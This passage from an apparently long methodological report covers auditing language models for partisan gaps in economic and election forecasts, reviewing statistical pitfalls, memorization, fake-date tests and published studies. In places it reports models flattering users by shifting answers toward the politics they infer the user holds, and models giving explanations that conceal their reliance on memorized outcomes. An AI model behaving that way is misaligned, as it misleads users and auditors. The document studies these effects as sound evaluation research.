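$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2}{2000}+\frac{1^2}{2000}}\approx0.03,$$

and the confidence interval would shrink to between 0.24 and 0.36. That precision is false. Fifty answers to one question reveal a lot about that question but very little about how the gap changes with the wording. With these numbers, a model that had no party gap on average across all possible templates would still appear to have a statistically significant one about half the time.

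This mistake is common in AI research. Miller recalculated the standard error for a reading test in which many questions shared the same passage, and the correct figure was three times the naive one, about the same ratio as in the example. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 percent too small. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent several CVs to each employer, which raised a similar issue, and they checked that their result was still significant after allowing for it.

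Collecting more answers to the same templates would barely reduce the standard error. Randomness within the 50 answers accounts for at most about 0.04 of the 0.36 variance in the template gaps. Even with unlimited answers, the standard error would fall only from 0.095 to about 0.089. Doubling the number of templates would lower it to 0.067.

The templates must differ in more than wording. If the 40 templates were really ten questions in four paraphrases each, and the paraphrases of a question always gave the same gap, there would be only ten independent observations. The standard error would then be about 0.19, and a gap of 0.30 would no longer be significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, not individual paraphrases.

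The auditor should report the gap in percentage points. Some studies instead divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences, which would give 0.5 here. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as substitutes for survey respondents, warns that a tiny shift can look large on this scale if it is nearly the same every time. For example, an average gap of 0.02 points with a standard deviation of 0.01 would give a very large standardized effect of 2.0, even though a 0.02-point difference in growth is too small to matter.

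### Placebo swaps

A statistically reliable gap may have nothing to do with politics, because almost any change to a prompt can change a language model's answer. A *placebo swap* changes something that shouldn't affect the forecast and measures the gap in the same way. The auditor could replace one leader with another from the same party, or change the president's home town or favorite sport. Changing the home town or sport is the cleaner test, because two leaders of the same party may have different economic plans. Swapping leaders works best when the prompt also gives both the same policies.

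AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) show in *From Leniency to Suspicion* why an audit should also measure the effect of irrelevant details. They studied whether AI fact-checkers are more likely to doubt a social media post if its author has a lower-status job. Training had changed some models' reactions to the author's job, but it had also changed reactions to the author's favorite color by up to the same amount. They therefore counted the job as having an effect only if that effect was larger than the usual effect of irrelevant details such as favorite color, star sign and pet.

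Their correction is easy to adapt. The average squared gap across the placebo swaps, minus the average squared standard error, estimates how much irrelevant changes really move the forecast. Call this variance $\sigma_{placebo}^2$ (or zero if the result is negative). The adjusted standard error is

$$SE_{adj}=\sqrt{SE^2+\sigma_{placebo}^2}.$$

In the example, if $\sigma_{placebo}$ is 0.08 points, the standard error rises from 0.095 to 0.124, and the confidence interval widens to between 0.06 and 0.54. The interval still excludes zero, so the party gap is larger than an irrelevant change would explain. If $\sigma_{placebo}$ were 0.15, the interval would include zero.

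Placebo swaps measure how sensitive answers are to wording. To measure the randomness in answers to a single prompt, the auditor can run it twice unchanged and compare the two sets of answers. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, recommend that every fairness audit report this "noise floor."

### When the audit finds nothing

An audit that finds no gap is informative only if it could have detected one. One check is to change something that should matter, such as raising the unemployment rate in the prompt from 4 to 9 percent, and see whether the forecast moves. AlDahoul and Zaki gave some authors a history of false posts. This changed the responses of all seven commercial models they tested on the study's main measure, which for most models was a rating from 0 to 100. But when they asked only for "true" or "false," the answers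 of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed. An audit using one-word answers could have missed real effects in those models.

Another check is to add an artificial gap to the data and see whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran added a gap of 0.50 to one set of rankings, and their analysis estimated it at 0.48. When they added a gap of 0.10, the estimate was 0.08, with too much uncertainty to rule out zero.

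To conclude that a model treats the parties equally, the auditor needs to choose in advance the largest gap that would be too small to matter, then show that the true gap is smaller. If that limit is 0.1 points, the usual test requires the 90 percent confidence interval to lie entirely between −0.1 and +0.1. With 40 templates and a standard deviation of 0.6, the interval extends about 0.16 points on either side of the estimate, so the audit would fail even if the estimated gap were exactly zero. It would need about 100 templates to pass with an estimate of zero.

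### Differences that averages hide

Two sets of forecasts can have the same average but different spreads. Suppose a model always predicts 2 percent growth under party A, but under party B half its answers are 1 percent and half are 3 percent. The average gap is zero, but anyone who asks only once about party B will get a forecast one percentage point lower or higher than the forecast for party A.

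The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic* detects such differences. It is the largest difference between the two parties, at any growth rate, in the share of forecasts at or below that rate. In this example it is 0.5, because half the forecasts for party B are at or below 1 percent and none of those for party A are.

Eliseev and Seleznev tested whether such a difference could be due to chance by collecting 100 forecasts for each version of a prompt, shuffling the version labels 10,000 times, and recalculating the statistic after each shuffle. With many templates, the auditor should pool the forecasts and swap the party labels on all of a template's forecasts together, because shuffling individual answers would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent.

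### Many outcomes, one plan

An audit of four outcomes at three horizons produces 12 gaps. Even if none were real and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5 percent level would be 46 percent.

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 12 tests, the threshold becomes 0.0042, and the 0.30-point gap in the example just passes, with a p-value of about 0.003. If the auditor tested five models on all 12 outcomes, the threshold would be 0.0008 and the same gap would fail. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is less strict and is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings below 5 percent. Vohra and Ravikiran used it for their 36 planned comparisons.

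No statistical correction can account for tests that an auditor ran and didn't report. The auditor should therefore write down the main outcome, the templates, the rules for refusals, the statistical tests, and the exact models and settings before collecting any answers. The choice of model and settings can greatly affect the results. Young and Matthews tested 24 combinations of models and settings on the same medical cases, and the share of answers recommending a high opioid dose for the same patient ranged from 6 to 93 percent.

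AlDahoul and Zaki's project shows how a flexible analysis can mislead. At one stage, they adjusted for the fact that training had made a model better at telling true claims from false ones. The adjustment created an apparent bias of 0.069 on their scale, although the unadjusted change was only 0.011 and disappeared on new claims. They still looked for unexpected patterns, but when they found one, they wrote down what it predicted and tested it on 400 claims they had not used before. A swap audit could test such patterns on new templates.

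## What can make a swap audit give the wrong answer?

A correctly run swap audit can still find a party gap unrelated to politics, or miss one that users would see. The risk is greatest when the questions are about past years, because the model may have been trained on data showing what happened.

### Remembered outcomes

In a swap audit of past years, a model's knowledge of what happened can look like political bias. Auditors may still choose past years because the known outcomes let them measure errors as well as gaps. Suppose a prompt gives US economic data from late 2019, names the president's party and asks for growth in 2020. A model might answer −2 percent when the party is "Republican," because that matches history and its training text covers the pandemic. It might forecast 2 percent when the party is changed to "Democrat," because the prompt no longer matches history. The swap gap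 would be four percentage points in favor of Democrats, but none of it would reflect a belief about either party.

Memory can also hide a bias. If the model recognized 2020 from the economic data alone, it might forecast −2 percent for both parties. The gap would then be zero, even if the party's name would affect its forecast for an unfamiliar year.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) measured how much OpenAI's GPT-4o remembers by asking it for the values of economic statistics, giving it only the name of each statistic and a date. For dates from 1990 to September 2023, just before its training data end, its average error was 0.03 percentage points for the unemployment rate and 0.15 for GDP growth. For later dates, the errors rose to 0.26 and 0.95 points.

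Newer models also recall a good deal about past events. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 1,300 prediction-market questions that were settled in 2023 and 2024. Recall seemed strongest for elections and economics, the two subjects that a party swap combines. When a model incorrectly recalled the past events most similar to a new question, its forecast tended to be worse than when it couldn't recall them at all.

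An auditor can't rule out memory just because a model's answer differs slightly from the published figure. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found that language models mix the first published version of a statistic with later revisions, and data for one period with data for others, so a remembered figure may be slightly off.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether growth in particular quarters would exceed 2.5 percent. It was right 97.6 percent of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0 percent for quarters after. For quarters that came after its training, it was right only 40 percent of the time.

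Hiding names and dates is also unreliable. The same researchers removed the names, numbers, places and dates from executives' remarks to investors, and GPT-4o still identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. An audit that replaces the United States with an invented country should therefore invent the economic figures too, because a model might recognize a real quarter from its growth, inflation and unemployment rates.

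### The fake date tests

Eliseev and Seleznev designed two tests of whether a model's forecasts for past dates can be trusted. In fake date test I, two prompts contain the same economic statistics and instruction to ignore everything after a cutoff three years before those statistics. One prompt gives the real date, such as May 2005, and the other gives the date as February 2030. A model that followed the instruction would have no information about the economy at either date beyond the statistics in the prompt, so its forecasts should have the same distribution under both prompts.

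Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed this test for growth, inflation and interest rates. The test used statistics from 80 quarters between 2005 and 2025. Including the real date in the prompt made an especially large difference around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the pandemic. Every model made lower forecasts from the November 2008 figures when the prompt included the date. For May 2021, the date led all three to forecast more growth, because it let them identify the recovery from the pandemic.

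Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check whether it used its memory, because the models' explanations often gave no sign of it. For November 2008, DeepSeek-V3.1 could argue plausibly from the statistics alone that a recession was coming. But when the prompt moved the same statistics to 2030, it treated inflation as the greater danger.

Fake date test II moves the cutoff forward to the real date of the statistics, so the model may use everything known at the time. It tests for a different problem. A model has far more background information about 2005, including speeches and policy debates, than it can have about 2030, so a good record on past dates could exaggerate how well it will forecast the future. This test is informative only for models that pass the first one, so Eliseev and Seleznev did not run it.

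A failure on test I doesn't prove that a model recalled the outcome, because the date itself could affect the forecast. When Eliseev and Seleznev compared dates too late for the models to know anything about, the forecasts still changed somewhat, but usually much less than between the real and fake dates. The three models they tested were open-weight and answered without extended reasoning, so current models might do better. An auditor can check a model by running the party swap with both a real and a future date. If the gap between the parties' forecasts changes a lot, the result for the real date is suspect.

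### Questions that resolve after training

Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a model's answers about a period in its training data can't be used to measure how well it would have forecast that period. The model could get an answer right through skill or memory, and it could get one wrong through a forecasting error or by imitating what it knows forecasters believed at the time. A party gap is ambiguous in the same way, because the auditor can't tell how much of each answer is a forecast.

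If the outcome became known only after training ended, the model can't have memorized it. Eliseev and Seleznev recommend using the model's release date as the cutoff, because the stated training cutoff is often vague. The auditor also has to keep the answer out of the prompt and the search results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, describes how web searches can reveal outcomes when researchers test a system on past questions.

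Results from past dates can be misleading. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts were about as good as existing benchmarks when prompts simulated past dates, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date.

In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a clean test by collecting AI estimates before the official figures could be looked up. For six months, four AI systems with web search made hourly estimates of 16 US economic indicators, stopping when the government published each figure. The best system, GPT-5, did about as well overall as a survey of professional economists. When the researchers let the systems continue for five days after publication, the estimates jumped to the official figures.

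However, clean outcomes accumulate slowly, and for a while they all come from the same presidency. A few of them also aren't enough to validate results from earlier years. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that a small sample can easily fail to reveal a large difference between memory and skill.

One alternative is to train models only on text from up to a chosen year. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model from scratch for each cutoff, so the 2020 model's training data contains nothing from 2021. But such models have generally been far smaller than commercial ones, and a party gap in a small model is weak evidence of the gap in a leading chatbot.

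An auditor can also measure how familiar the model is with each prompt. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) does this using the probabilities that a model gives to the least predictable fifth of the words in a text. If these are unusually high, the text was probably in the model's training data. Meta's Llama-3.3 predicted share prices better from familiar headlines than from unfamiliar ones, which suggests that memory helped. For Llama-2, the link between familiarity and accuracy disappeared for headlines published after its release. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a party gap depends on familiarity, but only for models that reveal these probabilities.

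The simplest way to test the party label is to set the question in the future, as in the earlier prompts dated March 2029. The model's training data can't include the outcome under either party, though the model can still use the record of past presidents, as any forecaster may.

### Guessing who is asking

A model may respond as if a prompt came from a particular kind of person, even when the prompt says nothing about the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models in April 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used the 500 Pew Research Center survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree most, and changed only how the user introduced themselves.

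| User's introduction | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

The researchers also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. The models chose the answer Democrats favor 75 percent of the time when the user was not introduced, compared with 87 percent when the user was introduced as a progressive Democrat and 19 percent when introduced as a conservative Republican. When asked who the user probably was, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. Introducing the user as a university researcher hardly changed the models' answers to the survey questions.

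An ordinary political questionnaire may therefore measure how a model answers a user it infers to be a left-leaning academic. Törnberg and Schimmel do not conclude that the left lean is an illusion. When they introduced the user as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American," the answers changed very little, so the results without an introduction may describe many everyday conversations fairly well.

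The two political introductions differ in effect partly because a share that starts above 70 percent has less room to rise than to fall. A model might also treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative view. Törnberg and Schimmel doubt that this explains everything, partly because the models that leaned furthest left also moved furthest right, but that pattern comes from only six models.

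In a swap audit, both versions of the prompt come from the same apparent user, so anything about that user that raises both forecasts equally cancels out. The gap is still misleading if the model favors the party it expects the user to support. Let $G$ be the gap between Democrats and Republicans without sycophancy, and let $s$ be the amount that sycophancy adds for a Democratic user and subtracts for a Republican one:

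$$\text{gap}_{Dem}=G+s,\qquad \text{gap}_{Rep}=G-s.$$

If self-described Democrats get a gap of 0.5 percentage points and self-described Republicans get −0.1, then $G$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.3. If the same audit with no introduction finds a gap of 0.45, the model is responding to the anonymous user much as it does to a Democrat, and the apparently neutral prompt gives a gap more than twice $G$. These equations assume sycophancy is equally strong in both directions, which the survey results give some reason to doubt, so it is safer to report the gap separately for each kind of user.

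Users can also reveal their politics without naming a party. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, stored opinions about guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination in ChatGPT accounts, then asked about other topics in new conversations. Answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often for accounts with conservative opinions, and "democracy" and "global" more often for accounts with liberal opinions. The study was small and used GPT-4o, but it suggests that an audit with memory turned off could miss differences that regular users see.

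Neither study asked for economic forecasts. A growth forecast may be harder to sway than an opinion because it has a correct answer and the prompt can supply relevant data. Whether sycophancy changes forecasts, and by how much, has to be measured directly.

### Assigned roles

A regime swap changes the president, while giving a model a role, such as "You are a Republican economist," changes the forecaster. In the earlier table of human economists' forecasts, roles correspond to columns and regimes to rows. Comparing two roles under the same president therefore can't show whether the model forecasts differently under a different president.

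An auditor could pair each partisan role with each president and calculate the same difference-in-differences that Kay and colleagues calculated for real economists. That would be a reasonable way to study how well a model imitates partisans, but it wouldn't show how the model forecasts without a role.

Expert biographies changed GPT-4o's typical error by only 0.01 percentage points, but this is little evidence of how political roles would affect forecasts, because Iadisernia and Camassa had screened out biographies that expressed opinions. One rejected character believed that the central bank's influence on financial markets was holding back growth, the kind of belief that might affect a forecast.

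Asking a model to play different experts is also a poor way to get more independent observations. In a typical survey round, at least half of the simulated experts gave exactly the same forecast for next year's growth.

### Missing answers

If a model forecasts growth under one candidate but sometimes refuses to under the other, the remaining answers may not be representative. For example, if it refuses mainly when its forecast for candidate B would be low, the average of its remaining forecasts for B will be too high.

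Refusals can be very common and depend on details that seem unimportant. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on Swiss referendums. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the questions when given a short summary in German, but 13 percent when given the full official text. Grok 4.20, in contrast, refused more often when the German text was longer. Barmettler also cites a study in which Gemini's refusal rate reached 79 percent during the 2024 European elections.

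The auditor can estimate how much refusals could change the result by filling in the missing answers with extreme values. Mistral's model refused to answer 42 percent of the referendums posed in Romansh, one of Switzerland's national languages, and voted yes on 82 percent of the rest. Its yes share across all of them would have been about 48 percent if every refusal had been a no, and about 90 percent if every refusal had been a yes.

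For growth forecasts, the auditor first has to choose a plausible range, from $L$ to $U$. If a model refuses a share $r$ of the questions and its other answers average $m$, the average with no refusals would lie between

$$(1-r)m+rL \quad\text{and}\quad (1-r)m+rU.$$

Suppose the model answers every question about party A, and its forecasts average 2.4 percent. It refuses 30 percent of the questions about party B, and the forecasts it does give for B also average 2.4 percent, so the measured gap is zero. If the missing forecasts could be anywhere from 1 to 4 percent, the full average for B is between 1.98 and 2.88 percent. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 0.42 points in A's favor to 0.48 in B's. With a refusal rate of 3 percent, the true gap would be at most about 0.05 points either way.

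In a party audit, replacing every missing answer with the same middling value could pull the two parties' averages together and hide a real gap. *AIA Forecaster* uses a similar method for a different purpose, and it is a sensible way to test whether a system's accuracy is exaggerated. When search results may have revealed a question's outcome, the paper assumes, as a worst case, that the system would have answered 50 percent.

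Refusals alone can also create a gap. They caused most of the difference in one of Eliseev and Seleznev's comparisons of Qwen3's inflation forecasts. The best remedy is to test several wordings beforehand and choose one that the model nearly always answers for both parties.

### Opinions and forecasts

Most research on the politics of language models uses questionnaires, and the models usually come out left of center. That may not mean they are also too optimistic about left-wing governments, because in Barmettler's study the same models looked different when he changed the test.

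He first gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. Their answers matched those of left-wing parties most closely. He then compared eight leading models' votes on 48 real referendums with the parties' official recommendations. He left out Gemini because it had refused too often. Agreement with the left-wing Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower than on the questionnaire, while agreement with the center-right FDP was only 6 points lower. On the referendums, most models' votes matched the recommendations of center or center-right parties most closely.

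Barmettler's explanation is that models endorse progressive principles but become more cautious about specific laws. But some of the questionnaire's proposals were also quite specific, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The two tests also differed in other ways. The questionnaire allowed four answers and included arguments for and against each proposal, while the main referendum test allowed only yes or no and provided a short summary. Memory of the results may also have affected the answers, since GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 98 percent of the referendums.

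A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict which side it took in the referendums. With only eight models, that is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, but it is reason enough not to assume that a questionnaire score carries over to another task.

Inferring the accuracy of a model's forecasts from its questionnaire score is even less reliable, because the questionnaire covers opinions about what a government should do, while a forecast is about what will happen. A model could favor a higher minimum wage on grounds of fairness and still predict that employment will fall. It could also score exactly in the center and yet predict higher inflation whenever a prompt names a Democrat.

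A general tendency to reject change could also look like party bias. In the referendums, Grok voted yes on only 6 percent of the proposals and Mistral's model on 17 percent, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. If a model were similarly pessimistic about the economic effects of change, it would predict worse results for whichever party promised more reforms. An auditor can check for this by testing each policy in both directions, such as raising a tax and cutting it by the same amount. A model that predicts lower growth in both cases than if the tax stayed the same is probably reacting to change itself.

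## Do language models predict better outcomes under one party?

In the most direct test published so far, from late 2024, language models predicted a better 2025 for the United States under Kamala Harris than under Donald Trump. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the leading models of 2025 or 2026, so the evidence on newer models comes from related tasks, such as predicting elections, wars and share prices.

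### Two versions of 2025

The test comes from *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions* (2024) by Max Ghenis, who runs PolicyEngine, a nonprofit that makes software for simulating economic policies. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok to write a scene set in January 2026, in which a senior Federal Reserve economist drafts an analysis of the 2025 data. The prompt named the winner of the 2024 election and listed real GDP per person from 2009 to 2023. The model had to describe the economist's thoughts about what had affected the economy, then end with a single number for 2025. Ghenis also asked about poverty and air pollution, and ran 500 trials for each model and measure.

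| Outcome in 2025 | GPT-4o: Harris compared with Trump | Grok: Harris compared with Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP per person (2017 dollars) | $388 higher | $802 higher |
| Supplemental Poverty Measure | 1.76 points lower | 3.42 points lower |
| Fine-particle pollution (micrograms per cubic meter) | 1.26 lower | 1.51 lower |

GPT-4o-mini's gaps went in the same direction. Claude and Gemini refused to answer, so the results leave out models from two leading developers. Refusals can also distort comparisons within a single model.

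The GDP gaps are about 0.6 percent for GPT-4o and 1.2 percent for Grok, measured against the $68,500 that the prompt gave as an example answer. A president who takes office in January 2025 can't change growth in 2024, so these gaps amount to about 0.6 and 1.2 percentage points of one year's growth.

A careful reader of the historical record might defend GPT-4o's gap. The historical difference between Democratic and Republican presidents is 1.80 points. Shrinking it toward zero gave an expected gap of 0.3 to 1.3 points, or 0.16 to 0.64 points after removing the part that looks like luck. A reader defending Grok's 1.2-point gap would have to make no allowance for luck and believe strongly that presidents influence the economy.

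Grok may simply have relied on the raw averages. When a user asked which party had the better economic record over the past 30 years, it gave growth since the Second World War, 4.23 percent under Democrats and 2.36 percent under Republicans, according to The Independent's *Musk's own Grok chatbot declares Democrats better for the economy than Republicans*. Those figures match Frankel's but cover a much longer period than the user asked about. The Economic Policy Institute puts the gap since 1981 at only 0.39 percentage points.

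The pollution forecasts are harder to defend. Emission rules take years to write and enforce, and weather and wildfires affect pollution from year to year more than the president does. The federal annual limit for fine-particle pollution is 9 micrograms per cubic meter, so a difference of 1.26 or 1.51 within twelve months of an inauguration would be very large. The forecasts probably reflect a learned association between Democrats and support for cleaner air, with no adjustment for how long policy takes to work.

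The poverty gaps are also large, with Grok's 3.42 points representing more than 11 million people. The poverty rate can change that much because this measure counts taxes and government benefits. It rose from 7.8 percent in 2021 to 12.4 percent in 2022 as pandemic aid ended. Harris campaigned on a bigger tax credit for families with children, which could have reduced poverty if Congress had passed it quickly. But GPT-4o's training data ended in 2023, before she became the candidate, so it can't have included her program. The model's forecasts must have been based on information about her as vice president, her party and Trump.

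### What the Harris and Trump test leaves open

All 500 trials for each measure used the same wording, so they show almost nothing about how the gap would change with another prompt. The test also had no placebo swap, such as replacing Harris with another Democrat.

Prompts that name different candidates also differ in the party, the person, the expected policies and whether the government changes hands. Harris belonged to the administration already in office, so a model that is pessimistic about any change of government would have favored her, and might have favored the Republican incumbent in 2020. Part of the gap could also come from errors about the policies themselves. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) studies such errors, which a model can make even when the prompt names no party.

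Another problem is the fictional scene, which Ghenis chose because earlier research had found that models forecast better when telling a story. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gave models the same news articles with and without a narrative prompt and found that they forecast worse with the narrative prompt. The scene may also exaggerate a party gap, because the prompt names the president and then has a character explain what affected the economy, which makes the president the obvious explanation.

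Most importantly, the test measured a swap gap, not regime bias. The forecasts for Trump's presidency could be compared with what happened in 2025, but Ghenis published only the differences between the forecasts for the two candidates. The forecasts for a Harris presidency can't be checked because she lost.

Newer tests of AI on the economy have better data but don't vary the party. Zhao and colleagues compared their AI systems' 2026 estimates with those of the Federal Reserve, a simple statistical model and economists surveyed by Bloomberg. In three separate checks, they found no evidence that the AI systems were copying the economists. That is mildly reassuring, because copying could also have passed on a partisan slant.

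### Harris's popularity

Researchers can use opinion polls to check predictions about both sides, because pollsters measure the popularity of both candidates even though only one becomes president. If a model predicts that 60 percent of voters like one candidate and 45 percent like the other, the 15-point gap might be correct, and polls can show whether it is.

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared language models' predictions about the 2024 candidates with five polls taken between July and October of that year by Ipsos, ABC News, Quinnipiac, Gallup and CNN. Almost every day, the models were asked what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll after the election that they had a favorable opinion of Harris, or of Trump.

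All nine model configurations overestimated Harris's popularity. The median prediction was that about 60 percent of voters would view her favorably, which was roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted more than 80 percent, although the polls showed opinion of her almost evenly divided. Errors about Trump were smaller and had no consistent direction. The predictions were typically 5 to 8 points too low compared with Quinnipiac and Gallup, and too high compared with the other three polls.

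The signed error was much larger for one candidate than for the other, which is the equivalent of regime bias in predictions of popularity. This is better evidence of a fault than the gaps Ghenis found, because those gaps might have been accurate.

The models may have overestimated Harris because they knew less about her, rather than because they favor Democrats. Parikh and colleagues point out that Trump had been in the news constantly for a decade, while Harris had only just entered the race. Models without web access had to guess her standing from older and thinner material. Their predictions for Trump also fell within about 10 points of each other, a far narrower range than for Harris, as one would expect if they knew more about him. Testing the models on a little-known Republican would help separate the two explanations, because a model that favors Democrats should not overestimate that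 candidate as well.

Models that could search the web changed their answers more often, but their answers were not consistently closer to the polls. The models had access to the latest polls but evidently didn't always use them well.

The comparison is imperfect because the prompt asked about an exit poll of people who had voted, while three of the five benchmark polls covered all adults and another covered registered voters. That difference could explain a few points, but hardly 30. Individual predictions also sometimes departed from the averages. On one day in September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that only 42 percent would view Harris favorably and 51 percent unfavorably. Some models are missing from the results because they didn't give numbers. Claude 3 Haiku refused to predict opinion of Harris but answered the same question about Trump.

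All these models are now old. A model could also be badly wrong about how many people like a candidate and still correctly predict that candidate's effect on the economy.

### Hidden election forecasts

The answers came from a larger project, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), which put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models from July to November 2024. Many of the models refused to predict the winner, but the researchers worked out a forecast anyway.

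They asked each model how all voters would answer an exit-poll question, and then how Trump voters and Harris voters would answer it. Everyone who votes for one of the two belongs to one of these groups, so the overall figure must be a weighted average:

$$p_{all}=w\,p_{Trump}+(1-w)\,p_{Harris}.$$

Here each $p$ is the share of a group giving a particular answer, and $w$ is Trump's implied share of the vote. Suppose a model predicts that 40 percent of Trump voters, 10 percent of Harris voters and 22 percent of all voters will call crime the most important issue. Then $w$ is 0.4, and the model has implicitly forecast a Harris win. (The study also included people who had voted for Joe Biden, because some models did not know that he had left the race.)

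GPT-4o's implied forecast depended on the subject of the questions. Its picture of the electorate looked more like Harris's voters on issues such as education, immigration and climate change, and more like Trump's on questions about the candidates, the performance of the federal government or the prospects of the next generation.

Sometimes the answers contradicted each other, so no forecast could fit them. GPT-4o predicted that the share expecting a better life for the next generation would be lower among all voters than among Trump, Harris or Biden voters, which is impossible for any mixture of the three groups.

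Cen and colleagues also asked which candidate best fitted various descriptions. The models linked Trump with "divisive" and "corrupt" and Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable," but the two candidates scored about equally on "competent," "qualified" and "trustworthy." A model can therefore describe one candidate much more warmly without rating that candidate as more capable, and competence is probably more relevant than warmth to an economic forecast.

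These results make it hard to assign a single political lean to a model's predictions. GPT-4o's implied forecasts favored Harris on climate change but Trump on the federal government. A party gap in growth forecasts could also be specific to growth, which is a reason to test inflation, jobs and poverty separately.

### Elections with and without polls

Adding background information to the prompt can reverse a prediction. *FlockVote* (2025) used language models to simulate voters in the 2024 election. Without background information, most models produced too many Democratic votes. When the researchers gave every model the same neutral background, all of them predicted a Republican victory in Pennsylvania, which Trump won. The paper appeared a year after the election, so training data that included the result may have helped some of the models.

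Small changes to the prompt affected the predictions nearly as much as the background did. Predicted support for the Democrats ranged from 36.2 to 58.6 percent after trivial edits. Changing the order of the two candidates in the response format was enough to make simulated swing voters switch sides. A swap audit should therefore reverse the order of the parties whenever it names both.

*I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026) describes an informal test of ten current chatbots, including Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, about two weeks before the 2026 midterm elections. When given polls, betting market odds and Wheeler's own forecasts, all ten predicted that Democrats would win the Senate. Without that material, six predicted that Republicans would keep it.

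Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44, so the six chatbots that forecast without polls were wrong in the Republicans' favor, the opposite of the error about Harris's popularity. But their error isn't good evidence of a Republican lean. Democrats held 47 seats before the election and needed to gain four, which a forecaster without polls could reasonably have thought unlikely. Wheeler also took only one answer from each chatbot.

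*Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five polling organizations' final surveys with the results of six close Senate races that year. The organizations' average errors ranged from 2.10 to 7.15 points, and every miss of more than 5 points underestimated the Democrats. An AI that copied the worst of these polls would have looked biased toward Republicans. Copying the polls in 2016 and 2020, when they underestimated Trump, would have made it look biased toward Democrats.

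Forecasts of different races in the same election tend to be wrong in the same direction, because they rely on the same polls and are affected by the same late changes of opinion. A hundred races on one night are therefore much closer to one independent observation than to a hundred. A researcher would need results from several elections, preferably with different winners, to find a partisan lean in the forecasts.

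### The same words from a different party

Swapping party labels on a fixed text removes most of these complications. Vallejo Vera and Driggers did this with 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, asking models to classify each as positive, neutral or negative toward immigration. Their experiment tested how models judge a text rather than what they forecast. One statement was "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." In the other versions, "We" became "We Greens," "We Social Democrats" and so on.

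The four models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Compared with no label, the Green label made them 13.9 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive, and the Social Democratic label 6.7 points more likely. The far-right Freedom Party label made them 15.9 points less likely.

In the original experiment, which used ten human coders, the Green label raised the chance of a positive rating by 22 points. The models' 13.9 points aren't comparable, because they are an average over all statements, including many so clear that no label could change the answer. The human estimate takes account of what each statement says. With the same method, the Green label raises the models' chance of a positive rating by 45.6 points, from about 14 to 60 percent for a statement of typical content.

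The models also reacted to the two moderate parties, which had no detectable effect on the human coders. But this contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the statistical method measures a label's effect relative to the unexplained variation in the answers. The models ran at a temperature of zero, and the researchers took the majority answer from ten runs, so the models' answers had less random variation than those of ten people.

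A model can be right to react to a party label, because the label can carry useful information. The statement about a "modern and objective" policy is vague, and it plausibly means something different coming from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models could predict the votes of members of the European Parliament. Naming a member's political group made the predictions more accurate for most groups, especially those far from the center. For the centrist Renew group, GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 88.5 to 89.9 percent.

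Models in that study were generally most accurate on centrist and liberal groups, and more accurate on far-right groups than on far-left ones. A model that simply favored the left might be expected to do better on the far left. But accuracy doesn't show the direction of the errors, and the votes had already taken place.

The Austrian experiment makes it likely that a party's name would also affect an economic forecast, at least when the rest of the prompt is vague. We can't infer the size of that effect from the experiment, because a forecast prompt with detailed economic data gives a model less reason to rely on the party's name than a one-sentence slogan does.

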